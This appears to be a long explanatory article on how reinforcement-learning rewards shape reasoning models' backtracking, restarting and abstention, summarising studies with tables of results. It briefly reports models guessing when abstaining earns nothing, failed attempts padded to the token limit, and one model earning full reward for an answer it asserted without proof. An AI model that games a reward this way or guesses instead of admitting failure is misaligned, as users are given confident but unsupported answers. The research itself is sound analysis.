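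Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If we ignore the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the correct answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| Follows a dead end, turns back and reaches the correct answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| Five attempts that give wrong answers | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Says "I could not solve this" | 0 | −0.58 |

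Abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 1% chance of guessing correctly receives an average reward of 0.01 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Unless developers penalize wrong answers, the reward in effect gives no penalty for using more tokens and no credit for stopping, so the best policy is to keep trying until the token limit.

That teaches a model to keep working on the problem rather than to stick with one solution path, because the same reward favours switching whenever another approach is more likely to succeed in the remaining tokens.

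The original version of GRPO may encourage long failures more directly, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gets eight times the penalty per token of one with 16,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this can make wrong answers progressively longer, and proposes a version without the division. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the corrected version has less bias but noisier updates.

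The size of this effect is disputed. The same rule favours short answers among correct ones, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this roughly balances the pressure towards long wrong answers in GRPO. Even if average length stays balanced, a model could still learn to write short correct answers and long wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's rule wrote longer wrong answers than right ones. Failed searches tend to run longer anyway, so the rule may explain only part of that gap.

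### Which steps get the credit?

Training rewards the second attempt in the group of eight as a whole, so it reinforces the dead end as well as the useful decision to turn back. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

*TRIAGE* (2026) describes an agent that had to put toilet paper on a hanger in a simulated household. The agent succeeded in 22 steps, but the researchers judged that ten of them had set it back. GRPO would reinforce all 22 steps equally.

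On average, outcome rewards still discourage wrong turns that lower the chance of success. Suppose half of a model's attempts take a certain wrong turn and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 60% of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is −0.2 with the wrong turn and +0.2 without it. But each attempt's own advantage is either +1 or −1, so it takes roughly a hundred attempts with the wrong turn for the average to stand out clearly from chance.

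If the wrong turn wastes tokens without reducing the chance of success, the two averages are equal and the outcome reward does not discourage it. A model with a high token limit can therefore learn to recover from dead ends without learning to avoid them or leave them quickly.

Conversely, training discourages the good steps in failed attempts. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed solutions to hard mathematics problems. More than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step, so a failed attempt often contains a lot of sound work. They argue that penalising this work can make models more verbose or more likely to switch approaches too soon. If so, the same reward could contribute to both long failures and underthinking.

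### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard problems. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time. On a set of Olympiad-level problems that Yang, Bai and colleagues used, more than 80% of groups contained no successful attempt at the start of training.

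These are the groups in which a model most needs to learn when to stop or try something else. Yet an attempt that uses its whole budget on one hopeless idea gets the same advantage, zero, as an attempt that tries five different ideas. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise argues that the method fails on the problems where guidance would help most.

It isn't obvious that these models would benefit from leaving their path, however. Yang, Bai and colleagues took 334 problems that a 4B model had failed 128 times each and sampled more attempts from different starting points:

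| Starting point | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.098% |
| Just before the first mistake | 0.073% |
| Just after the first mistake | 0.071% |
| Just before the mistake, with a corrected step added | 1.56% |

Removing the mistake made almost no difference, and a fresh attempt helped very little. The model lacked a good next step. The same model wrote the corrected steps, but it did so while looking at a reference solution. On problems this far beyond a model's ability, staying on a failing path barely lowers its chance of success, so staying would barely meet the better-exit test.

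### Where backtracking comes from

Models learn to reconsider their work when trained with an outcome reward. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, its success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in its traces rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

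These counts overstate how much the model's habits changed, because its traces were also growing longer, the word list included "but" and "however", and DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200. In the paper's best-known example, the model writes that it has had an "aha moment" while solving an equation with nested square roots. It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did at the start. The printed excerpt shows the model rechecking its work but not changing its approach.

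Reinforcement learning may also amplify a habit models already have. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before this training had begun. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a 3B model on eight kinds of puzzle without any worked examples. Most of the traces reached an answer without backtracking. In Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, the model did backtrack, but it tended to redo the whole calculation instead of locating the error.

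Cai and colleagues then tested how much backtracking the worked examples should contain. They generated solutions with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound decision. Models imitated these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Wrong turns in each example | Arc-1D (patterns in a row of cells) | Countdown | Sudoku |
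|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number of wrong turns in the training examples was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and five for Sudoku, and the researchers conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. Three puzzles are weak evidence for that rule. Training could also be unstable, since a 3B model scored 28.9% on Sudoku after examples with five wrong turns but zero after examples with one or ten. The Countdown result is firmer, because one wrong turn was best for all three main models and for the newer Qwen3.5-2B.

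In Countdown, training on examples with too much backtracking did as much harm as training on examples with none. One likely reason is that an example with three wrong turns teaches a model to make wrong turns as well as to reverse them.

Without worked examples, reinforcement learning failed completely on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount a model earned for correct formatting alone. The model never found a correct solution, so training could not reinforce the habits that lead to one.

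### A proof about learning to turn back

Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can teach efficient backtracking where imitating perfect solutions can't. They represent a chain of thought as a walk through a maze. W corridors lead from a fork to W end points. One end point is the target, but nothing at the fork shows which. Each corridor splits at K places into L parallel lanes that soon rejoin.

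A model that imitates only the shortest solutions learns to always move forward. These solutions never visit a dead end, so the model's backward moves stay as random as they were before training. On the way back from a dead end, it repeatedly reaches points where one path leads towards the fork and L lanes lead back towards the dead end. It has a 1 in L + 1 chance of choosing correctly, and a wrong choice sends it all the way to the dead end again. The expected time to find the target therefore grows in proportion to W × L^K.

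A model trained by reinforcement learning visits dead ends during training and learns to keep backtracking until it reaches the fork. Its expected time grows only in proportion to W × K. With 15 corridors (W), 15 splits in each (K) and five lanes per split (L), Wei and Kim's trained model took about 900 steps. For the imitating model, W × L^K is about 460 billion.

The result depends on a length penalty. Every walk in this maze eventually reaches the target and earns the same reward for success, so only the penalty for each step makes a short walk score higher than a long one. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on steps to work similarly, but they don't prove it. They prove that a model can learn to backtrack efficiently when wasted steps are penalized, but the ordinary outcome reward doesn't penalize those steps directly.

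The maze also removes the hardest part of deciding when to turn back, which is recognizing that a path has failed. A dead end in a maze is obvious, whereas a false assumption in a proof can support pages of plausible reasoning. Even the successful model walks to the end of every corridor before turning back, which is sensible only because it gets no earlier sign of failure.

Wei and Kim also prove that imitation can teach a new model to backtrack efficiently if it learns from the traces of the model trained by reinforcement learning, because those traces include dead ends and the way out of them. This is consistent with the Countdown examples, where well-chosen wrong turns helped.

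### Fewer ways to begin

Training can make a model more accurate while reducing the number of approaches it tries. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied this in Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, a 3B model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 59.6% to 38.5%, and the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

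This makes restarting less useful. If every problem had a 28.5% success rate and attempts were independent, eight attempts would solve 93% of problems. The trained model solved far fewer in 256 attempts, because it solved some problems often and others never.

The loss was concentrated at the start of each solution. Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to known valid solutions early and late in training. Tokens before the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely. The model could still complete many of the neglected solutions when given the opening. Supplying a first number and operation, such as "Let me try: 4 *", raised the share of attempts that ended in a valid solution of that kind from 1.8% to 21.2%.

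Adding a workable first step to the model's own failed traces also worked. On problems the model had lost the ability to solve during training, this led to a solution of that kind 17.6% of the time. The failed work was still in the prefix, so it did not prevent the model from taking another route. Asking for a different method was much less effective, raising the share of valid solutions found from 11.1% to only 12.5%. This pattern resembles the effect of practice on Luchins's water-jar puzzles.

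Training does not always cause this narrowing. OLMo-3 7B, which had two other kinds of training before reinforcement learning, improved from 44.7% to 61.3% on six mathematics benchmarks while the variety of its first calculations barely changed. Variety fell by 30% in a Qwen model of similar size that went straight to reinforcement learning. The two models differ in other ways too, so the order of training may not fully explain the difference.

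Training on worked examples can have the same narrowing effect. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow chains of calculations that forked, with only one branch leading to the requested value. The examples showed the correct branch but not the reason for choosing it. With more training, the models succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. They also became very confident in the branches they chose at the forks, whether right or wrong.

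When Nguyen and colleagues wrote the same solutions backwards from the target, which removes the forks, the loss disappeared. Adding a short explanation of each choice also prevented it. In a separate test, they found that the first word of a trace could determine whether a model backtracked. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces tended to check and revise their work when the trace began with "Okay", but to go straight through when it began with "To". On arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, forcing an opening like "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%.

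This narrowing can look like escalation of commitment, but it is different because the model has done no work on the problem when it writes its first word. A model that has only one way to begin will return to it after a failure, and a model whose confidence is the same on right and wrong branches has little to steer it off a wrong one.

### Do models already know when to stop?

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* argues that a model can have a usable sense of when to stop and still not act on it. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, three reasoning models often continued well after first reaching the right answer. In one example, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452.

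The researchers then extended several traces at once and kept those with the highest average probability per token under the model. On 100 problems, this raised a 7B model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. When the end-of-reasoning marker appeared in one of these traces, it usually ranked first among the options by the same measure. Ordinary sampling can miss such endings because it uses only the next token's probability, which may be low for the marker.

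Part of this improvement may come from searching among several traces rather than from knowing when to stop. But the model could learn the shorter style when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and used their search to produce two of the eight attempts in each group. On the 500 problems, the model's average response fell from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Ordinary GRPO also shortened responses, to 4,470 tokens, so reinforcement learning with an outcome reward doesn't always make a model write more.

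These results mainly concern stopping after success, when the model has the right answer and is only rechecking it. To leave a failing path, the model must detect that it does not have the answer and is unlikely to reach it this way. High average probability may be a poor guide to whether a path is failing, given how confident Nguyen and colleagues' models were on wrong branches. A direct test would check, at points along failed traces, whether the model's confidence falls when its continuation success rate does.

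## Which training signals teach a model to restart?

Reinforcement learning with an ordinary outcome reward teaches models to recover from some bad starts. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), it raised a model's recovery rate after corrupted openings from 7.8% to between 40% and 46%, counting only continuations that did not openly announce a correction. *BODHI* found that models trained this way recovered from distracting text in mathematics problems more often than distilled models did.

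Three methods from 2026 try to teach restarting more effectively. One rewards the model for deciding to restart, another has it practise from the openings of its own failed attempts, and the third gives it examples of failed branches and the points to return to.

### How early attempts go wrong

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from two small models, using competition problems suited to each model's ability. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones were correct less often. Some of this pattern would appear in any process that stops when it finds an answer, so their analysis of what happens inside failed attempts is more informative.

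They cut incorrect responses at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, had the model continue from each cut, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy from the question alone. In most cases, accuracy had already fallen substantially by the 20% mark. Their lower threshold for a substantial fall was a relative drop of 25%, so a problem that the model normally solves 60% of the time would meet it once continuations succeeded less than 45% of the time. As in the other prefix experiments, part of this drop occurs because only failed attempts were used.

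In one of their examples, a problem from the 2025 AIME, the model had to find the values of k for which a line touches a circle. In the long, failed response, the model first derived the correct equation for the line. It then derived the line again from two points, but put k in the wrong coordinates and got a different equation. It never compared the two. At the end it checked its values of k against the wrong equation, which they satisfied, and answered 76 instead of 77. The model had started well and then abandoned a correct result, although the researchers present this as a misguided start. Going back to the first equation would have been better than starting again.

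### A reward for restarting

Under the training prompt, the model can end an attempt by writing "It's better to redo the question" if its approach has become unclear. The model writes eight full responses to each question. Each response is cut at a random point in its first 80%, and the model then writes eight continuations from each cut, or 64 per question.

A continuation earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it ends in a restart, it earns the estimated chance that fresh attempts would succeed:

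reward for restarting = P(correct) × (1 − P(restart)^R) ÷ (1 − P(restart))

P(correct) is the share of continuations from the other seven prefixes that end in a correct answer, P(restart) is the share that end in a restart, and R is the number of restarts allowed. Suppose P(correct) is 0.5, P(restart) is 0.2 and R is 3. The first fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. With probability 0.2 it ends in another restart, so the second attempt adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The third adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.02. The reward for restarting is the sum, 0.62.

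If continuations that finish from a certain prefix succeed 10% of the time, finishing has an average reward of 0.1 and training favours a restart, but at 80% finishing has a higher average reward than restarting and training discourages a restart. This is close to the stopping rule, except that the reward ignores the number of tokens used, so training can favour a restart that needs another 8,000 tokens over finishing an attempt that needs only another 200.

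The limit on restarts matters when a model restarts very often. If 90% of attempts end in a restart and 5% are correct, five allowed restarts give about a 0.20 chance of a correct answer, while unlimited restarts would give a 0.50 chance. Wang and colleagues used a limit of five in training.

Continuing a random response from a random point should succeed about as often as starting a new one, so these continuations can be used to estimate the success rate of fresh attempts without sampling any separately. The estimate came closer to the success rate measured over 1,024 independent attempts per question as the number of prefixes or continuations increased.

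The restart reward also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If six of the eight continuations from the prefix with a 10% success rate finish and two restart, there is a 53% chance that all six answers are wrong. Ordinary training provides no signal from a group of wrong answers, but here each restart receives a reward of 0.62, so the advantage formula gives each restart +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

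However, the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the restarts would get the same +1.73 even if they had earned only 0.02. Training can therefore push towards restarting as strongly on a problem the model almost never solves as on one it usually solves. This may help explain why, on questions the original model never solved, the trained model almost always restarted instead of answering.

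### What the restart reward achieved

The share of attempts that ended in a restart rose from 0.5% to over 30%. In the 14B model whose training the researchers describe, restarts became much more common in the first 20 training steps and then gradually declined. Early restarts tended to follow superficial signs of trouble, such as a trace close to its token limit. Later ones seemed to depend more on whether the approach and its assumptions were sound, although this comes from reading a selection of traces.

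The researchers compared their method with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and let both generate the same number of tokens during training. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, one of school arithmetic problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Before training | Standard training (DAPO) | Restart reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | Not reported | 41.7% | 47.5% |
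| Qwen2.5-14B Base | Not reported | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.9% | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.2% | 55.9% | 60.5% |

The gains are consistent, but models trained with equal compute can still use different amounts when answering. The models trained with the restart reward could begin again until they produced an answer. If 30% of attempts end in a restart, each answer takes 1.43 attempts on average, and hard questions take more. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted every attempt, including abandoned ones, and took a majority vote among the answers. On this measure, their method was consistently ahead only with more than 64 attempts, and with few attempts it could do worse than standard training. When they counted tokens instead, on the 2025 AIME, their method's accuracy improved more with extra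 compute than that of the alternatives they tested.

Restarting at random would not improve accuracy. Suppose 50% of attempts are correct, 30% are wrong and 20% end in a restart. With unlimited restarts, the model gets 62.5% right. If the abandoned attempts would also have succeeded 62.5% of the time, letting them finish would have given the same accuracy. The gains therefore suggest that the model mostly abandoned attempts with poorer prospects, or that the training improved its reasoning in other ways. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the standard training lacked both the restart option and the practice at continuing from prefixes.

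Under standard training, traces with wrong answers were noticeably longer than traces with correct ones, and the researchers found many failed attempts in which the model tried to extend or patch a flawed beginning. Under the restart reward, correct, wrong and abandoned traces were similar in length.

They argue that the restart option discourages guessing, since a model that isn't confident can begin again. One of their own examples casts some doubt on this. The model had to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. After a dead end it restarted, tried a = 1/2, found one pair that worked and asserted without proof that there were no others. The answer was correct, so the model would earn the full reward despite the missing proof.

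This training also produces most of the data for a past-investment test, because the prefixes vary in length and the continuations from each one can be used to estimate its chance of success. Eight continuations per prefix would be too few to reliably match short and long prefixes with similar chances, but sampling more would be easy.

### Why rare restarts are hard to reinforce

An ordinary outcome reward can teach a model when to switch, but only if the model already switches often enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using tiny models in a puzzle world where they could calculate the best decision exactly. In one puzzle, a player has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest. On most chests, each try with the key has an 80% chance of working, but 5% of chests open only with the hammer. Every failed attempt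 looks the same.

The chance that the chest needs the hammer is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. If the player has one try left, the hammer is the better choice once this chance passes 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then switch.

Reinforcement learning lowered the probability the models gave the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. The models became more persistent after one failure and readier to switch after two, which was the right response in each case, although the reward depended only on winning.

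By contrast, none of 90 runs learned to switch in time when the games used for the first stage of training showed a timely switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures. These runs usually won with the key, so training made using the hammer even less likely.

Whether a run learned to switch depended on the number of groups containing at least one attempt that switched and won. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The exact threshold is specific to this puzzle world, where the largest models had 85 million parameters.

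The restart reward makes such successes easier to get. Each training step used 32 questions and 64 continuations per question, so even a restart rate of 0.5% would produce about ten restarts per step. A restart from a bad prefix also earns its reward immediately, without requiring a successful new attempt.

### Practising from failed openings

Kim and colleagues make recovery more common without adding a restart action or changing the reward. Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, uses problems that a model almost always solves, from which it normally learns very little. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will be correct 44% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that group.

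In one study, researchers ran a 1.5B reasoning model 128 times on each of 7,500 mathematics problems and found 2,147 that it solved between 121 and 127 times. For each of these, they took a failed attempt and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They sampled 32 continuations from each cut and kept the prefix whose success rate was closest to 50%. They then trained the model on continuations from these prefixes, with the usual reward for a correct answer.

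The prefix counts as part of the question, so when the model recovers from a mistake in it, this training reinforces the recovery but not the mistake. Ordinary training reinforces both. The prefixes used with the restart reward also count as part of the question, so mistakes in them are not reinforced either.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
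|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training on all 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| Ordinary training on the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| Ordinary training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| Training from failed openings of the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 44.5% |

The comparison with the same 2,147 problems is the most useful because the failed openings are the main difference. The advantage over new problems is too small to matter, and it almost disappeared when longer answers to the new problems were allowed, which raised their score to 44.4%.

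The method doesn't depend on hitting 50% exactly. Targets of 25% and 75% gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%, and cutting off every failed attempt at its halfway point gave 44.3%. A second round with new failures from the trained model reached 45.0%, but mixing in problems the model found harder lowered the average to 42.3%.

Finding rare failures takes a lot of compute. The full procedure used 3.32 billion tokens to identify suitable problems and 1.94 billion to choose the prefixes. Kim and colleagues estimate that simple shortcuts would reduce these totals to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion.

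When successes are scarce, successful prefixes can be more useful for training than failed ones. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts new attempts only from successful prefixes. Failed prefixes can still lead to right answers. At the latest failed prefix tested, 36% of groups had both right and wrong answers. The paper leaves failed prefixes out because successful ones should teach the model more for the same budget.

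### Recovering from bad openings and trusting good ones

To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues used 131 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from parts of its own failed and successful attempts. These are the results when the researchers kept the first 30%:

| Model | From the question alone | From a failed attempt | From a successful attempt |
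|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on new medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained from failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The failed opening lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of the model trained on such openings by only 6.5. The good opening also helped the trained model less, adding 12.1 points instead of 20.0. General improvement in mathematics doesn't explain this pattern, because the model trained on new problems was about as accurate as the model trained on failed openings when given only the question, but lost 16.9 points after a failed opening.

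Path dependence fell on this measure after training. Accuracy had been 32.0 points higher after a good opening than after a bad one, and the gap narrowed to 18.6 points. But a model that ignored its opening completely would have no gap, so the smaller gap could mean that the model had learned to find mistakes, or only that it had learned to rely less on what it had already written.

The second explanation is plausible because every opening in the training set came from a failed attempt. The model was never trained to continue from the opening of a successful one, so it could earn rewards by treating its earlier work as generally suspect. The comparison is imperfect because each model continued its own attempts, and the trained model's failed attempts may have had less flawed openings.

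Still, the loss of trust did not outweigh the benefits on ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.6% even on the easiest benchmark, where most attempts already succeeded. A model much too ready to discard good work would probably have done worse there.

### Training on failed branches

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) use imitation to teach a model to recover. The model solves a problem one action at a time, and each action can add a step, give a final answer, or return to an earlier numbered step and say why.

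The model first trains on correct solutions. It then explores other continuations while a program checks every step, and the results form a tree. If a branch leaves a correct solution after step 2 and becomes invalid at step 5, the training example contains the whole failed branch followed by an instruction to return to step 2. Other examples show the model how to continue from sound steps. Exploration begins near the end of each solution, where little work remains, and gradually moves back to the start.

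When the model backtracks, the software deletes the failed branch from the model's context. It can leave a short note with the reason the branch failed and the branch's first and last steps. These notes improved results on small Sudoku puzzles, probably because a model with no record of a failure can easily repeat it.

The clearest test used mazes in which the model could see only the exits from its current position, so a move could look fine and lead to a dead end several steps later. A 0.6B model trained on 300 examples that included dead ends solved 76.5% of the mazes, compared with 3.8% for a model trained only on correct solutions. This fits Wei and Kim's proof that examples without dead ends do not teach efficient backtracking. However, as in their proof, the dead ends were obvious once reached, so the model only had to learn where to return.

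In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Training with failed branches raised the share of tasks that a 4B model solved to 50%, compared with 29% for training on correct solutions only. (The paper's summary puts the gain at 13 points, but its results show 21.)

Only a small part of this gain came directly from backtracking. On 25.2% of the tasks, only the model trained on failed branches succeeded, and it backtracked in just over 11% of those successes. Solutions that involved backtracking therefore account for roughly 3 of the 21 points. The rest probably came from choosing better next steps, since exploration also gave the model more examples of sound moves. Backtracking mattered more on long tasks. It appeared in about half of the successes on tasks that required 28 actions, although there were few of these.

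More training on returning to an earlier step did not always improve results. When Beresnev and colleagues trained the model on Sudoku with three passes over the failed branches instead of one, it chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles.

### Timely and needless departures

The three methods differ most in what they teach a model about leaving a good path.

| Method | What it teaches | Information it needs | How it treats a good path | Main tests |
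|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correct answers, and restarts in proportion to the success of fresh attempts | Correct final answers and many continuations of each problem | Discourages a restart when finishing is more likely to succeed | Five models with 3B to 14B parameters on mathematics and science |
| Kim and colleagues | Correct answers from failed openings | Correct final answers and a rare failure for each problem | Gives no practice with openings from successful attempts | One 1.5B model on mathematics |
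| Beresnev and colleagues | Sound steps, and returns from invalid branches | Correct solutions and a program that checks every step | Gives examples of continuing from sound steps | A 0.6B and a 4B model on mazes, Sudoku and Blocksworld |

When nobody can check the individual steps, the restart reward comes closest to teaching a model whether to finish or restart. It compares the two choices from both good and bad prefixes, and needs only the final answers. Failure-prefix conditioning also needs only final answers, but it provides a weaker training signal for distinguishing good prefixes from bad ones.

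Checking every step allows the most precise training and shows when the model left a path needlessly. Beresnev and colleagues call a return "perfect" if the model leaves a wrong branch and goes back to the last sound step. In the mazes, 48% of returns were perfect, compared with only 14% in Blocksworld. The model solved the maze in only 11% of runs that contained a return the checker couldn't confirm as a correction. Some of those mazes may have been harder, but unnecessary returns can waste some of the model's limited steps.

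A complete restart can also waste correct work when only the latest part of an attempt is wrong, as in the problem with the line and the circle. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* trains a small separate network to choose where in the attempt to go back to, rewarding each choice by the share of new continuations that succeed. The reasoning model is left unchanged, so it does not learn when to leave a path.

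All three methods depend on problems whose answers or steps a program can check, and they use models far smaller than the best current ones. Larger models may already restart more sensibly, or may make mistakes that are harder to notice. Longer tasks are also a harder test of when to restart. *Continue or Restart?* studied recorded runs of coding agents and found that, when replacement runs had no token limit, using an early prediction of failure to choose which runs to restart worked about as well as choosing at random. When the original run and its replacement had to share 75,000 tokens, letting the original run continue solved more tasks than restarting in all four settings.

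## Which training signals teach a model to stop when it cannot solve a problem?

Restarting helps only if a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding. On the 334 problems that a 4B model had failed 128 times each, fresh attempts succeeded about once in a thousand tries. A model could recognise every dead end on such a problem, restart each time, and still run out of tokens without finding an answer. Continuing and restarting both have success rates close to zero here, so under the stopping rule the model should abstain.

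Neither the restart reward nor an ordinary outcome reward teaches a model to stop when it cannot solve a problem, because neither rewards giving up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites results from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of 20 datasets, where fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

### What models do with puzzles beyond them

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on Countdown puzzles with three to eight numbers. More numbers make the puzzle harder without requiring extra knowledge. Under ordinary instructions, the models almost never abstained, however often they failed. Inviting them to admit failure helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model, but gpt-oss-120b still did not abstain.

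The researchers looked more closely at how Qwen3-32B responded when invited to admit failure. They sampled several answers to each puzzle and counted the puzzle as within the model's ability if more than half were correct. The model answered a puzzle beyond its ability in 20% of cases and abstained on one within its ability in 3.4%. Among the hardest puzzles, it abstained on only about 30% of those it couldn't solve. Its answers to puzzles beyond its ability were two to three times as long as its abstentions.

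Guan and colleagues call these failed attempts futile reasoning. The most common kind, 57% to 68% of cases depending on difficulty, was a plausible derivation containing a mistake. In one puzzle, a model had to make 17 from eight numbers, using each once. It found an expression that equals 17 but uses the 6 twice, then checked the numbers one by one and wrongly concluded that it had used each once.

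Such mistakes are unnoticed errors rather than escalation. In another 30% to 40% of cases, the model kept proposing new combinations until it ran out of tokens. This is closer to escalation, but abstaining earned no credit, so continuing could not score worse than stopping.

### When does an answer beat an abstention?

To make abstention worthwhile, Guan and colleagues score a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. As Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out, an answer with success chance p is then worth

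p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

on average. This is below zero when p is less than one half, so the model should abstain. At p = 0.3, for example, answering is worth −0.4.

If a wrong answer scores −λ, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). A penalty of 3 puts this threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 0.25 puts it at 20%.

A threshold of one half suits a user whom a wrong answer would hurt as much as a right answer would help. It is much too high if a program can check the answer. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, eight independent attempts have a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once, yet this reward teaches the model to abstain on all eight.

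### Rewriting failures as abstentions

A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains during training, just as rare switches were hard to reinforce in the puzzle with the key and the hammer. As part of their method, CaRL, Guan and colleagues therefore create the missing examples. For each failed attempt, they keep the reasoning but replace the final answer with "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:" and a short summary by the model. They give the rewritten attempt a score of 0 and add it to the training group alongside the original.

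Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and two are correct. The group then contains two correct answers, six wrong ones and six rewritten abstentions. GRPO's formula gives an advantage of +1.84 to a correct answer, +0.41 to an abstention and −1.02 to a wrong answer, so training favours abstaining over answering wrongly. If six of the eight attempts are correct, an abstention gets −0.50 and training discourages it. The switch occurs when half the attempts are correct. If all eight fail, the abstentions still get +1 and the wrong answers −1, whereas an ordinary outcome reward would provide no training signal.

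The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown and also tested them on Sudoku, which was not in the training. The futile rate is the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model did not abstain. In the study's ordinary training, an abstention scored −1, the same as a wrong answer.

| Model and training | Countdown accuracy | Countdown futile rate | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
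| 8B, before training | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| 8B, ordinary reward | 64.1% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| 8B, +1/0/−1 reward only | 62.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| 8B, imitation of correct answers and abstentions | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 8B, reward and rewritten failures | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| 14B, before training | 63.3% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| 14B, ordinary reward | 56.4% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 83.0% |
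| 14B, +1/0/−1 reward only | 68.2% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| 14B, imitation of correct answers and abstentions | 63.1% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 14B, reward and rewritten failures | 67.3% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

The full method nearly eliminated futile reasoning on Countdown without lowering accuracy. On Sudoku, it roughly halved the share of all puzzles answered incorrectly, from 47% to 23% for the 8B model and from 40% to 20% for the 14B model, but the 14B model's accuracy also fell by 5.9 points. Part of that loss may come from the reward, which favors abstaining when the chance of success is below one half. A model that does this gives up puzzles it would have solved 30% or 40% of the time.

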